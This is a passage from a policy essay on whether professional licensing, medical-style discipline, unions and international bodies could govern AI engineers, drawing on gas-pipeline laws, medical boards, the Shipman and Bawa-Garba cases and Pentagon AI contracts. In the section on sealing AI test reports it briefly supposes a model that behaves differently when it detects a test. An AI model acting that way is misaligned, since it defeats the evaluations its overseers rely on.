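Massachusetts changed its law within seven weeks of the NTSB's recommendation. Gas companies now need a professional engineer's stamp on plans for any work that the state regulator decides could pose a "material risk to public safety". The plans stay at the company, where the regulator can inspect them, according to ACEC Massachusetts' *State Passes Law Requiring Professional Engineers on Natural Gas Projects*.

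The NTSB then urged the other states with exemptions to remove them. It first counted 31 such states and later corrected the number to 34. CBS News' *NTSB Recommends Stronger Gas Regulations After Merrimack Valley Explosions* reports one official's complaint that every state requires a licence to cut hair, while most let people design a gas system without one. NSPE's *Federal Safety Agency Challenges License Exemptions* (2020) reports that the governors of the 31 states received letters asking for an update within 90 days.

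In April 2020, Virginia passed a law that kept the general exemption but required a professional engineer to take charge of any gas project that poses a material risk to the public. NSPE's *Old Dominion Enacts Law on PEs and Pipeline Safety* (2020) notes that the industry accepted this wording. A similar bill in New York passed one chamber but died in the 2019–2020 session, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*. A senator reintroduced the requirement in 2021.

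Congress did less. A Senate bill would have required gas companies to get a professional engineer's approval for certain tasks. In July 2019 senators rewrote it to accept any employee with the necessary "knowledge, experience, and skills", a change that NSPE (2019) criticised. Congress dropped the requirement for a professional engineer before passing its pipeline safety law in December 2020, according to AGA (2020), a summary by the American Gas Association.

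Publicly owned gas utilities had objected to the stamp in Massachusetts too. Their association argued that a licence is not the only way to show that someone has the right knowledge and skills (APGA 2019). This is true, but a licence also gives an engineer a duty to the public and can be revoked if the engineer breaches it, while an equally skilled employee without one depends entirely on the company.

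The campaign is a discouraging precedent for anyone who expects a disaster to lead to a licensing law for AI. The damage and most of the political urgency were in Massachusetts.

### The examination that 81 people took

In 1998, Texas became the first US state to license software engineers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) opposed licensing, calling it "premature" and doubting that it would make software more reliable (Hadley 2022, *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*). Experts who advised the ACM also objected that there was no agreed body of knowledge to test software engineers on, and that the general engineering exams covered subjects such as thermodynamics, which few programmers use.

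In 2006, Texas stopped granting licences on experience alone. Software candidates then had to take an examination in another branch of engineering until one in software existed, according to NSPE (2018). Ten state boards backed the creation of a national software examination, according to C+S Engineer, and candidates first sat it in 2013. Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings. Another 19 registered for April 2018, and NCEES discontinued it after April 2019. For comparison, almost 30,000 people sat the professional practice examinations for other kinds of engineer in 2024–25.

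Hadley attributes the failure to limited interest outside Texas, broad exemptions even in Texas, and weak enforcement. She thinks this is a bad sign for licensing AI developers, and expects checking AI systems before release to achieve more.

Her pessimism is justified for a voluntary licence. A programmer in 2013 could spend months preparing for the examination and gain almost nothing, because hardly any employer needed a licensed software engineer. The result would probably have been different if the law had required a licensed engineer's seal on the software in heart pacemakers, for example, because manufacturers would have needed people who could sign and would have paid for them to qualify. That still would not have answered the ACM's objection that nobody knew what to test.

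A licence for frontier AI might attract few candidates even if it were compulsory, because the companies training the most capable models might need only a few dozen people to sign for them. NCEES reviews the future of any examination that has fewer than 50 first-time candidates in two sittings in a row. A government would have to be willing to run an examination that a body like NCEES would consider too small.

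### When Quebec took over its engineers' order

In Quebec, engineers regulate themselves through a professional order, which grants licences and disciplines its roughly 60,000 members. In 2011 the province set up the Charbonneau Commission to investigate corruption in construction. Witnesses described how engineering firms had rigged bids for public contracts and made illegal donations to political parties. The commission published its report in November 2015.

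Many of the people involved were licensed engineers, so the order had good reason to act. But it was short of money, its leaders were fighting among themselves, and it had a backlog of disciplinary cases. In July 2016 the government decided that the order was no longer protecting the public properly and put outside administrators in charge. The engineers regained control in 2019.

These engineers had been dishonest despite being licensed, and their colleagues had been slow to discipline them. The public still had a remedy, because the law that gave the order its powers also let the government step in. Nobody could step in this way at a voluntary society such as the ACM.

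In AI, the same power would make it easier for a president to turn a licensing board against critics. Legislators could reduce that risk by requiring a court to agree that the board had failed before anyone could replace its members.

### Does licensing make the work better?

Disasters and scandals are poor evidence of how often licensing works, because nobody investigates structures that don't fail. Economists have compared places with stricter and looser licensing rules, mostly for occupations other than engineering. A 2015 White House review found that stricter licensing was associated with better quality in only two of the 12 studies it examined.

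The most encouraging evidence is about midwives. American states and cities began requiring them to be licensed at different times between 1900 and 1940. Mark Anderson and colleagues used these differences in timing to estimate that licensing reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%.

Stricter rules for dentists seem to have achieved less. Morris Kleiner and Robert Kudrle examined the dental records of 464 new US Air Force recruits who had grown up in states with different standards for dentists. Recruits from the stricter states did not have healthier teeth, although dentists there charged more. John Barrios found that when states began requiring accountants to complete a fifth year of higher education, fewer people entered the profession, and those who did were no better at the job by the measures he used.

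The dentists and accountants already needed a licence, and these studies measured the effect of making it harder to get. Many midwives had needed no licence before. AI engineers don't need one either, so a basic licence might improve their work more than the average study suggests, while adding years of compulsory training later might do little. But public health officials already knew that midwives should wash their hands, and few precautions for AI are both as simple and as well tested.

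No comparable study seems to have measured whether licensed engineers design safer structures. Such a study would be difficult because almost every large building needs an engineer's seal, which leaves few buildings without one for comparison. The gas industry offers a better test, since some states require a seal and others don't. Researchers could compare accident rates before and after Massachusetts and Virginia changed their laws, but serious accidents are rare, so an answer might take decades.

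### What would an AI engineer seal?

An engineering licence has the most force where the law requires a licensed engineer's signature before work can proceed. Building drawings suit this requirement well because they exist before the building does, another engineer can calculate from them whether it will stand, and an inspector can compare them with what the builders put up.

A trained model has no such drawing. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but the training process sets the billions of numbers that determine what the model does. Nobody can calculate from the code and data how the model will behave. An engineer who sealed the training code would be certifying the training process without anyone having tested the resulting model.

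AI engineers would therefore need to sign two documents. Before training, they could seal a plan that states how much computing power the company will use, how it will protect the model from theft, and which test results would make it stop. Before anyone used the finished model, including inside the company, they could seal a report on how the model behaved in tests and which uses those tests support.

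| | Building | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What the engineer seals | Drawings and calculations | A training plan, then a test report |
| When | Before construction | Before training and again before use |
| Who refuses to proceed without it | The city's building department | A regulator, or a data centre that the law forbids to run unsealed models |
| How others notice a later change | An inspector compares the building with the drawings | The model's digital fingerprint no longer matches the one in the report |

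The rule would need a threshold so that engineers didn't have to seal trivial updates. NiSource, the parent company of Columbia Gas, faced this problem after the explosions. It now requires a seal for any project that changes the system's pressure, for example, but not for many routine jobs. Similarly, the Irish proposal's "substantial change" could include training a model further or giving it new tools, but not correcting a spelling mistake in a menu.

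Test reports are also weaker evidence than structural calculations. Suppose a model gives no dangerous answers in 3,000 tests. The engineer can then be about 95% confident that it answers fewer than one in 1,000 requests dangerously. If people send the model a billion requests a day, that could still mean up to a million dangerous answers daily. Even this estimate assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test. An engineer could honestly seal a statement of which tests the model passed, but not a promise that it is safe.

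It also matters whether the person who signs works for the company. Hadley suggests that licensing the people who audit AI systems could help standardise their expertise. Outside auditors depend less on the company than its own engineers do, but an auditor who sees the model only at the end can't be in responsible charge of it, and might miss the same sort of omission that the two licensed engineers at Columbia Gas missed. An engineer inside the company could direct the tests from the start but would be under more pressure to approve the result. Cities deal with this by having their own staff check sealed drawings and inspect the site. A seal on an AI model would need a similar check by people whose pay doesn't depend on the launch.

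## How well doctors have policed one another

A seal on an AI model would mean little if engineers who misused the seal kept their licences. Mittelstadt lists the power to strike people off as one of the things medicine has and AI development lacks, but this power protects patients only if doctors use it on each other. They have had more than a century to do so, since Britain's General Medical Council (GMC) dates from 1858 and most American states had medical boards by 1900.

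### From complaint to sanction

Each American state disciplines its own doctors, usually through a board on which doctors hold most of the seats. According to the North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), eight of its 13 members are doctors, two are other clinicians and three come from outside medicine. An independent panel nominates the clinicians and the governor chooses from its nominees. California's board has eight doctors and seven members of the public. Both boards get most of their money from doctors' licence fees.

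In California, the medical board's staff first check whether a complaint falls within the board's powers. Investigators then collect records and interview people, and outside doctors review the care. If the evidence is strong enough, the state attorney general's office files a public accusation. Many doctors then settle. If a doctor doesn't, an administrative judge holds a hearing and proposes a decision, which a panel of board members can adopt or change.

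Few complaints against doctors lead to discipline. The Medical Board of California's *2024/25 Annual Report* (2025) records 9,707 complaints, 1,013 new investigations and 239 accusations in a year. The board revoked 24 licences, accepted the surrender of 60, put 116 doctors on probation and publicly reprimanded 97. Leniency explains at most part of the drop, since more than 1,500 of the complaints the board closed concerned matters outside its powers.

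The process is also slow. Investigations by the state's sworn officers took 542 days on average, and the average times for all stages add up to more than three years. An AI engineer accused of approving a dangerous model could approve several more in that time. The board can ask a judge to suspend a doctor before the hearing, and it obtained 30 such orders that year.

Britain has a single national regulator for doctors, the General Medical Council. Chamberlain (2011), in *The Hearing of Fitness to Practice Cases by the General Medical Council*, describes how two examiners, a doctor and a layperson, review each serious complaint. They send it to a hearing only if there is a realistic prospect of showing that the accused doctor is unfit to practise.

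| | California | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the regulator | Eight doctors and seven members of the public | Six doctors and six lay people |
| Who decides a contested case | A judge proposes a decision and board members settle it | A tribunal of doctors and lay people |
| Proof needed | Clear and convincing evidence | More likely than not |
| Who can appeal to a court | The doctor | The doctor, the GMC and the body that oversees the GMC |

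The last row matters most to patients. If California's board lets a dangerous doctor off lightly, nobody on the patient's side can appeal.

### Who reports a bad doctor

Doctors see each other's mistakes before any medical board does. *Physicians’ Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences* (DesRoches, Rao and colleagues, 2010) describes a 2009 survey that asked American doctors in seven specialties about colleagues who were incompetent or impaired, for example by drink. It drew 1,891 replies, a 64% response rate. In the previous three years, 17% of the doctors had personally known of such a colleague at work. Of those 309 doctors, 67% had reported the most recent case to their hospital or another authority.

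About a third kept quiet, and the true share may be higher because people don't like admitting it. But the researchers could not check whether the colleagues were incompetent. NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research for doctors, suggested that some doctors hesitate because incompetence is not always clear-cut. AI staff would have the same trouble telling a reckless colleague from one who reads an ambiguous test differently.

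In hospitals, 76% of doctors who knew of a case reported it, compared with 44% in practices with one or two doctors, who may depend on colleagues to send them patients. Only 45% of doctors trained abroad reported, compared with 73% of American graduates. DesRoches and colleagues suspect that outsiders feel more exposed to retaliation. That is discouraging for AI companies, which rely heavily on researchers from abroad.

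The most common reason for not reporting, given by 19% of the 309, was that they thought someone else was taking care of the problem. If three colleagues know about a dangerous doctor and each independently has a two-thirds chance of reporting, the chance that at least one reports is 96%. That chance could be far lower if each assumes that another will do it. With hundreds of people working on an AI model, more of them could report a problem, but each also has more colleagues who might do it instead.

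Only 109 of the 9,707 complaints to California's medical board, about 1%, came from fellow licence holders or professional societies, while 6,265 came from the public. Some doctors may complain anonymously or go to their hospital instead. Even so, the board depends heavily on patients, and AI engineering has no close equivalent. A patient knows who operated and often knows that something went wrong, but someone who loses money to a fraud written with the help of an AI model may not know a model was involved, let alone who tested it.

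### How often boards punish

The consumer group Public Citizen ranks state medical boards by how often they seriously restrict a doctor's practice, for example by suspending or revoking a licence. Oshel and Steinbrook, in *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards’ Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, found that Ohio took 1.82 such actions per 1,000 doctors a year, while neighbouring Indiana took 0.17. The national rate was 0.81, down from 0.92 in 2019–2021.

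Attributing the differences between states to their boards assumes that doctors are about equally bad everywhere. That is reasonable for two neighbouring states, but the figures have quirks. Nearly a fifth of California's licensed doctors live in other states, where a different board is more likely to hear about them. The figures show no serious action by Pennsylvania's main board in 2023, yet the Pennsylvania Department of State (2026) lists 16 suspensions that year. Even so, the elevenfold gap between Ohio and Indiana is hard to explain by record-keeping alone.

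The record on repeat offenders is worse. Since 1990 American insurers have had to report every malpractice payment to a federal database, the National Practitioner Data Bank. By the end of 2023 it listed 9,837 doctors with five or more payments, and 75% of them had never faced action by a medical board. A payment doesn't prove negligence, and patients sue surgeons more often than psychiatrists. But hospitals had also reported 933 doctors whom their peers judged an immediate threat to health or safety, and boards had never acted against 46% of them.

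David Studdert and colleagues found in 2016 that about 1% of American doctors accounted for 32% of paid malpractice claims over ten years. Doctors who had already lost or settled more claims were more likely to have another. A board could therefore prevent a lot of harm by closely watching only these doctors.

Many boards don't check the data bank for reports on their doctors. It will alert a board to any new report within a day for $2.50 a year per doctor, but in 2023, 32 boards had not enrolled any of their doctors. The public can't look up doctors there, and the American Medical Association has fought to keep it that way. Having the information isn't enough either. Massachusetts enrolled nearly all its doctors and still came 38th of the 54 boards in the ranking.

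Having more staff does seem to help. Marc Law and Zeynep Hansen compared American medical boards between 1993 and 2003 and found that those with more staff, and those more independent of the state government, disciplined doctors more often. Public oversight made no detectable difference. The national rate of discipline is below one doctor in 1,000, so excessive discipline is probably not the main problem, though more discipline is not always better.

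### How British doctors lost control of the GMC

Two scandals ended doctors' control of their own regulator in Britain. One was at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where 30 to 35 more babies died after heart surgery from 1991 to 1995 than would have died at a typical hospital. Stephen Bolsin, an anaesthetist there, had begun raising concerns in 1990. He later moved to Australia, saying he could no longer find work in Britain.

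The other scandal involved Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. In 1976 a court had convicted him of forging prescriptions to get drugs for his own addiction, and the GMC had only sent him a warning letter. In 1998 a doctor from a neighbouring practice told the coroner that too many of Shipman's patients were dying. The police investigated and found nothing, and Shipman killed three more people before his arrest.

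The GMC began by reforming itself. Under the Privy Council's *General Medical Council (Constitution) Order 2002*, it shrank to 35 members, of whom 19 were doctors elected by other doctors, so elected doctors kept their majority. Dame Janet Smith, the judge who led the Shipman inquiry, reported in 2004 that among most GMC members "the old culture of protecting the interests of doctors lingers on". Members elected by doctors had an obvious reason to treat doctors leniently.

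The government then abolished the elections. The Privy Council's *The General Medical Council (Constitution) Order 2008* (2008), which took effect in January 2009, made the GMC a body of 12 doctors and 12 lay people, all appointed. It has since halved in size but still has equal numbers of doctors and lay people. In 2008 the GMC had also lowered its standard of proof for allegations from "beyond reasonable doubt" to "more likely true than not".

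The GMC did become tougher, though it is hard to credit any one reform. According to GMC figures that Chamberlain obtained, it struck off 37 doctors in 2006, 60 in 2007, 42 in 2008 and 68 in 2009. Of the cases that reached a hearing, the share ending in striking-off rose from 17% to 25%. But much of the increase came in 2007, before either the new standard of proof or the new membership. Public anger after Shipman may have mattered as much as who sat on the council. An outside body had also gained the power to challenge lenient decisions in court, and used it six times in 2006 but never in 2010.

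Smith had wanted someone other than the GMC to judge the cases it brought. Parliament created a separate adjudicator, but ministers scrapped it before it opened, as Pulse reported, and told the GMC to set up its own tribunal. The tribunal became independent enough that the GMC wanted to appeal against its decisions, and the GMC gained the right to do so in 2015.

The GMC used that right against Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee doctor convicted of manslaughter after a six-year-old boy died of sepsis. She had made serious mistakes on a day when the ward was short of senior staff and the computer system had failed. The tribunal suspended her for a year. The GMC appealed and had her struck off in January 2018, but the Court of Appeal restored the suspension that August. Many doctors concluded that admitting a mistake could end their career.

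The government agreed that year to remove the right of appeal, but in March 2026 it proposed keeping it. Tom Dolphin, council chair of the BMA, the doctors' union, accused the GMC of "aggressively pursuing doctors and failing the public" (Tanner, 2026, *GMC reform plans condemned as 'betrayal' that won't fix 'broken regulator'*). The Bawa-Garba case gives the complaint some substance, though a union can be expected to dislike a strict regulator. The new rules are not yet law. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Reconsultation on reforming the General Medical Council's legislative framework* (2026) opened on 3 December and runs until February.

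### Psychologists and the Pentagon

A profession can also bend its rules to please a powerful customer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American military psychologists advised interrogators at Guantánamo Bay. In 2005 the American Psychological Association (APA), the profession's main voluntary body, set up a task force to decide whether helping with interrogations was ethical. Six of its nine voting members had ties to the military or the intelligence agencies. After one weekend of meetings, the task force decided that psychologists could take part, and the APA's board adopted the policy within days.

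Ten years later David Hoffman, a lawyer whom the APA had hired to investigate, found that APA officials had colluded with the Defense Department. The APA's ethics director had worked privately with a military psychologist to ensure that the guidelines restricted interrogators no more than the Pentagon's own rules did. Hoffman thought the main motive was to win favour with a department that employed many psychologists. He found no evidence that APA officials knew about abusive interrogations at the time, but concluded that they had avoided finding out. Several of the people he criticised dispute his findings and sued for defamation.

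In 2006 the American Medical Association and the American Psychiatric Association took a firmer line, telling their members not to take part directly in interrogations. The Pentagon responded by preferring psychologists for the job, so the doctors' refusal had little effect as long as another profession was willing to do it.

The APA's rules had force once it changed them. In August 2015 its council voted 157 to 1 to bar psychologists from national security interrogations, and within months the Pentagon sharply cut their work with detainees at Guantánamo. The APA can only expel members, but many states build its code into their licensing rules, so a military psychologist who ignored it could have risked losing their licence.

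An AI profession would be vulnerable in the same way. If the Pentagon were a major customer of the companies that employed the profession's members, a committee on military AI could easily fill up with people who worked on military contracts, since they would also know the subject best. The APA's members learned how the guidelines had come about only because a journalist published leaked emails, so a professional body for AI should at least publish its committee members' interests and the drafts they exchange with governments.

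### Doctors and executions

North Carolina's medical board challenged the state over doctors' role in executions and lost. The American Medical Association has told doctors since 1980 not to take part in executions, but it has no power over their licences. In January 2007 the board, which does, announced that it might discipline any doctor who did more than attend one. Executions stopped because state law required a doctor to be present and none would help.

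The prison department sued, and in May 2009 the state's Supreme Court ruled against the board by four votes to three. The legislature had created the board and had also required a doctor at executions, so the board could not punish doctors for doing what the legislature had asked. The medical board had acted on ethical grounds, unlike the state's dental board, which got into trouble for protecting its members' business.

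Other states have shielded doctors who take part in executions from professional discipline. In 2006 a federal judge barred a surgeon from Missouri's executions after he admitted that he was dyslexic and sometimes gave smaller doses than the state had said. The next year Missouri made it illegal to reveal who carries out executions and forbade licensing boards to discipline them for it. No American doctor is known to have lost a licence for taking part in an execution.

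Doctors' refusal to take part in executions has changed how states execute people more than whether they do. It helped to end executions in California, which has held none since two anaesthetists withdrew in 2006. But the United States still executed more than 40 people in 2025, and prisons elsewhere have relied on paramedics, technicians and the few doctors who are willing. In 2015 North Carolina passed a law letting other medical staff monitor an execution in a doctor's place, although litigation still blocked executions there for the next decade. Alabama called off an execution in 2022 because its staff couldn't get a needle into the man's vein, then executed him in 2024 with nitrogen gas, which doesn't require an injection.

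Some prisoners probably suffered more during executions because the best-qualified people stayed away. AI staff fear a similar outcome when they say that less careful people will finish the work. But a doctor's presence does not guarantee a painless death, and few people would expect the profession to help with something it considers wrong just because others would do it badly.

Private certification proved harder for states to override. In 2010 the American Board of Anesthesiology, which certifies specialists but doesn't license them, said it would withdraw certification from any member who took part in an execution by lethal injection. Many hospitals require certification, so losing it could shut an anaesthetist out of most jobs. A certificate for AI engineers, issued by a body that no legislature had created, could have similar force without any law if companies, insurers or large customers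 required it.

### What AI engineers could copy

A shared record would be the easiest thing to copy. Suppose a company dismisses an engineer for deleting a failed safety test, and a rival hires the engineer six weeks later without knowing why. With a database like the one for doctors, the rival or a licensing board could find out for a few dollars. The database would need safeguards, because a company could also use it to blacklist someone who had spoken out. If OpenAI could have entered the three researchers it dismissed in October 2026, they would have needed a quick hearing before an independent panel.

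How much the public should see is less obvious. North Carolina's board published 230 adverse actions in 2025 but also sent 459 private letters of concern. The General Medical Council (2026) objects to a draft rule that might make it keep sanctions public forever. A sensible compromise for AI would be to publish every serious finding about a model, since other companies' models may have the same fault, and to let an engineer's minor penalties expire.

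A duty to report would help more if it fell on companies as well as individuals, as it does on American hospitals. Individuals would need to hear what came of their reports, because 15% of the doctors who knew of a bad colleague had at some point kept quiet because they believed nothing would be done. They also need to be able to write honestly about their own mistakes. After the Bawa-Garba case, a government review recommended protecting the notes in which doctors reflect on what went wrong. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Reforming the General Medical Council legislative framework* (2026) would stop the GMC from demanding such notes for disciplinary cases. AI engineers could benefit from the same protection for the reviews they write after a model misbehaves.

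Britain's experience suggests that outside members are worth having, and they are easy to appoint, but they can't do much without investigators. California spends about $60 million a year on enforcement, or roughly $250,000 for every accusation it files. Its renewal fees bring in about $500 a year per doctor. At $500 each, 2,000 licensed AI engineers would raise $1 million a year, enough for about four accusations. AI companies would have to contribute much more, preferably through a compulsory levy so that they couldn't withhold money from a board whose decisions they disliked.

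Legal force is the feature AI engineers can't create for themselves, and even with it, striking off one engineer may not make a model safer. A surgeon who loses a licence stops operating, but a model stays in use after an engineer loses one, and the fault may lie in choices that hundreds of people made over a year. Bawa-Garba's case shows how unfair it can be to discipline the person nearest the harm for the failings of a whole hospital. A board for AI would therefore need to refer faults to a regulator that could withdraw the model.

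Licensing could also cover the managers above the engineers. After the deaths of babies at a Bristol hospital, the General Medical Council (GMC) struck off a surgeon and the hospital's chief executive, John Roylance, who had failed to act on warnings. Roylance appealed and lost, although he had been working as a manager and had not treated the babies. The GMC could punish him only because he happened to be a registered doctor. A law on AI could leave less to chance by requiring anyone with the power to order a release to hold a licence.

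## Rival companies, other countries and governments that push back

A licensing law applies only within its jurisdiction, and a union agreement usually covers a single employer. If organised staff refuse a piece of work, a rival company can take it on, their own employer can give it to another office, or developers abroad can do it. Their government may also overrule them.

### A rival takes the contract

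Palantir took over Project Maven after Google let it go. In 2026 the Pentagon cancelled its contract with Anthropic, a much bigger supplier, when the company would not drop its limits, and then signed one with OpenAI. The Anthropic agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* reports that the OpenAI contract allows autonomous "kill chains", in which software handles every step from choosing a target to striking it.

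Lovely lists seven companies that had agreed by May to let the Pentagon use their AI for classified work. If staff at each company had an even chance of stopping its deal, and the outcomes were independent, they would stop all seven less than 1% of the time. If only three of the companies had models good enough for the work, the chance of stopping all three would be one in eight. Lovely replies that staff at the replacement companies have leverage too, and that one refusal sets an example for others. Such examples would make the outcomes less independent and improve the odds, but so far staff at Google and OpenAI have not stopped their employers' deals.

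The replacement may also be worse. The California court found that immediately after blacklisting Anthropic, the Pentagon was still pursuing a contract with it and told the company "we are very close here". In August the government was discussing working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. It would have had less reason to keep talking if it had an equally good alternative.

### Moving the work to another office

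A union agreement at DeepMind in London would not cover Google's staff in California. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its American research group, in 2023, and staff in both Britain and the United States work on Gemini. If the London staff won a right to refuse military work, managers could give that work to American colleagues.

Boeing did something similar with a factory. Its machinists in Washington State struck for 57 days in 2008, and the next year Boeing chose South Carolina for its second 787 assembly line. An executive later said publicly that avoiding strikes was the main reason. Prosecutors at the National Labor Relations Board accused Boeing of retaliation in 2011, but they dropped the case that December after the union agreed to a new contract, and the line stayed in South Carolina. Boeing had to build a factory and train a workforce, while Google already has the offices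 and engineers.

Moving work is harder if only a few people in London understand it. The right to refuse would therefore have more effect in specialised research than in routine engineering. Unions could also organise in several countries at once. In 2021, unions representing Google workers in ten countries formed an alliance called Alpha Global, but it began without a binding agreement with the company. A more modest step would be for the London agreement to require Google to tell the ethics body when it moves a project that staff have refused, without preventing the move.

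### How far behind other developers are

The best Chinese models are probably three to ten months behind the American frontier, depending on the test. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that it matched a score Anthropic's best public model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November, but these gaps grow by a day every day until someone releases a better open model.

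Other measures mostly give a longer lag. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag for open-weight models since January at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gets 4.4 months by comparing how long a task each kind of model can handle. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures the gap in hacking and other cyber skills. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide because developers can train for a public test, even by accident, but these results predate Kimi K3.1 Pro.

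*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3%. That figure is a poor measure of how far behind China is in time, because a percentage depends on how the test awards points. On the index Raschka uses, Kimi's score is 8% below the leader's. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the true lead is longer.

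If staff at every leading American company stopped work on more capable models for six months while Chinese developers continued at their usual pace, the Americans would still be ahead at the end only if they had started with a lead of more than six months. A three-month lead would be gone halfway through the pause. *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that both countries' governments have expressed concern about AI's risks but keep racing. Staff therefore can't count on either government to arrange a matching pause.

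### Why Chinese engineers can't organise independently

Chinese AI engineers could not lawfully form a union like the one DeepMind's staff want. Every union in China must belong to the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, which the Communist Party controls, and the next level up in the federation must approve each new branch. China removed the right to strike from its constitution in 1982. Strikes still happen, but the police can detain organisers for disturbing public order.

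Even working through China's official union federation can be dangerous. In 2018 workers at Jasic, a maker of welding equipment in Shenzhen, tried to set up a branch at their factory. The company dismissed the leaders, and the police detained about 30 workers and supporters when they protested. Several large technology companies have official branches, but managers often run or heavily influence such branches.

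Programmers found a partial way round this in March 2019, when an anonymous developer created a page called 996.ICU on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The name referred to working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week, and ending up in intensive care. More than 200,000 accounts bookmarked the page within weeks, and contributors listed companies that demanded these hours. Supporters also wrote a software licence that barred companies breaking labour law from using their code. Several Chinese web browsers blocked the page, but blocking GitHub itself would have hurt China's software industry. Staff at Microsoft, which owns GitHub, signed a letter urging the company to keep the page up.

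In August 2021 China's Supreme People's Court and labour ministry said that 996 schedules were illegal. The law had long limited overtime, so they were promising better enforcement of an old rule. ByteDance and Kuaishou ended their regular six-day weeks that summer, but long hours remained common elsewhere. The protest probably helped, as did public anger over workers' deaths and a wider government campaign against technology companies. But it left no organisation that could make a second demand. Its supporters were also asking for something they were already entitled to by law, whereas engineers who opposed a military model would be challenging the state.

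China's professional bodies have more room to act, mainly when they agree with the government. In May 2019, because of American sanctions, the IEEE, an international engineering society, stopped employees of the Chinese company Huawei from reviewing papers. The China Computer Federation responded by suspending cooperation with the IEEE's communications society. The IEEE lifted the restriction within days, after American officials clarified the rules. The federation also ranks academic conferences, and universities use its list to judge researchers. It could use the list to encourage safety research, or to reward papers that report a model's faults. But it can't stop anyone from working as a programmer, and a dissident rival would struggle to register because Chinese rules discourage two societies in the same field.

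### Where international bodies get their power

Seafarers faced a similar problem long before AI staff did. A shipowner can register a ship in Panama and hire a crew from the Philippines, which leaves the crew's own union with little power over the owner. The International Transport Workers' Federation has campaigned against this practice since 1948. It now negotiates pay with a group of international shipping employers, and its agreements cover thousands of ships.

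The federation enforces these agreements in ports. An inspector boards a ship and compares the crew's payslips with the agreement. If the owner has underpaid the crew, the inspector demands the missing wages. Where the law allows it, dockers or tug crews may refuse to handle the ship until the owner pays. An idle ship can cost its owner tens of thousands of dollars a day, so paying the wages is often cheaper. Dockers also have a reason to help, because the agreements generally reserve cargo work for them instead of the crew.

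This method has legal limits. The *Universe Tankships* case, which began when the federation had a ship held up at Milford Haven in 1978, narrowed the meaning of a trade dispute in Britain. The European Court of Justice held in the *Viking* case of 2007 that unions resisting a ferry's move to the Estonian flag had to show that their action was justified and proportionate.

Data centres are AI's closest equivalent to ports, since every model has to run on somebody's computers. But a company can copy a model to another data centre in hours, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft own many of the data centres that staff would want to use against them. Advanced chips are a narrower bottleneck, because most come from TSMC in Taiwan, which relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. Workers at either company could in theory act like the dockers, but they would gain nothing from it.

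Governments already use this bottleneck. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, though mainly to preserve its lead, and it can relax the rules when trade matters more. The Center for AI Safety reported in 2026 that Nvidia was restarting production of its H200 chips for export to China. AI staff could lobby for chip sales and cloud contracts to require outside safety tests. These requirements would apply to companies whose staff can't organise.

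Engineering educators have a gentler kind of control. Under the Washington Accord of 1989, accreditation bodies in six English-speaking countries agreed to treat each other's approved engineering degrees as equivalent. More than 20 countries and territories now take part, including China since 2016. The members periodically review one another, and a body that lets its standards slip can lose its full status. Universities care because their graduates may need a recognised degree to register as engineers abroad. A sister agreement, the Seoul Accord, covers computing degrees, but AI companies can hire people without such a degree. An agreement on AI training would have much more force if several countries first required AI engineers to hold a licence.

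The Pugwash conferences had no formal power. Joseph Rotblat, who had left the atomic bomb project, helped organise the first in 1957, when 22 scientists from ten countries met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. They came as individuals and talked in private, so they could explore ideas without committing their governments. The conversations mattered because many of the scientists also advised those governments.

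In 1962 American and Soviet participants in the Pugwash conferences suggested monitoring nuclear tests with sealed, automatic earthquake detectors. Nikita Khrushchev accepted a few such stations, but the two countries could not agree on how many inspections to allow. In 1963 they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but kept testing underground. Pugwash helped the two sides understand each other, but it could not make either accept inspectors.

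AI has a similar channel in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, prominent Chinese and Western scientists agreed on red lines, including that no AI should copy or improve itself without human approval. But most of the participants were academics, and staff at leading companies have trade secrets to protect. Governments can also block such contact. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

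| Body | Point of control | Nearest equivalent in AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport workers' federation | Ports | Chips and data centres | Governments and companies control them, not workers |
| Washington Accord | Recognition of degrees abroad | Recognised training for a licence | No country yet requires the licence |
| Pugwash | Scientists' access to their governments | Shared conferences and private dialogues | Company staff may be unable to attend or speak freely |

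### How a government can overrule a refusal

A government can use security clearances to choose who does its secret work. In 1954 the American government withdrew the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb and later opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb. The Supreme Court held in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that an employment board couldn't review the merits of a decision to deny one. An AI company might employ hundreds of people who would object to a classified project, but the government needs only a small cleared team. The team's colleagues may never learn enough about the work to object to it.

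Governments have also banned unions on security grounds, and an order of this kind ended the union contract at the EPA. Britain banned unions in 1984 at GCHQ, its electronic intelligence agency. Margaret Thatcher's government offered staff £1,000 each to give up their union rights, and later dismissed 14 who refused. The House of Lords upheld the ban because judges would not question the government's view of national security. A new government lifted it in 1997. GCHQ's staff worked for the state, however, and ministers would probably need new legislation to ban unions at Google.

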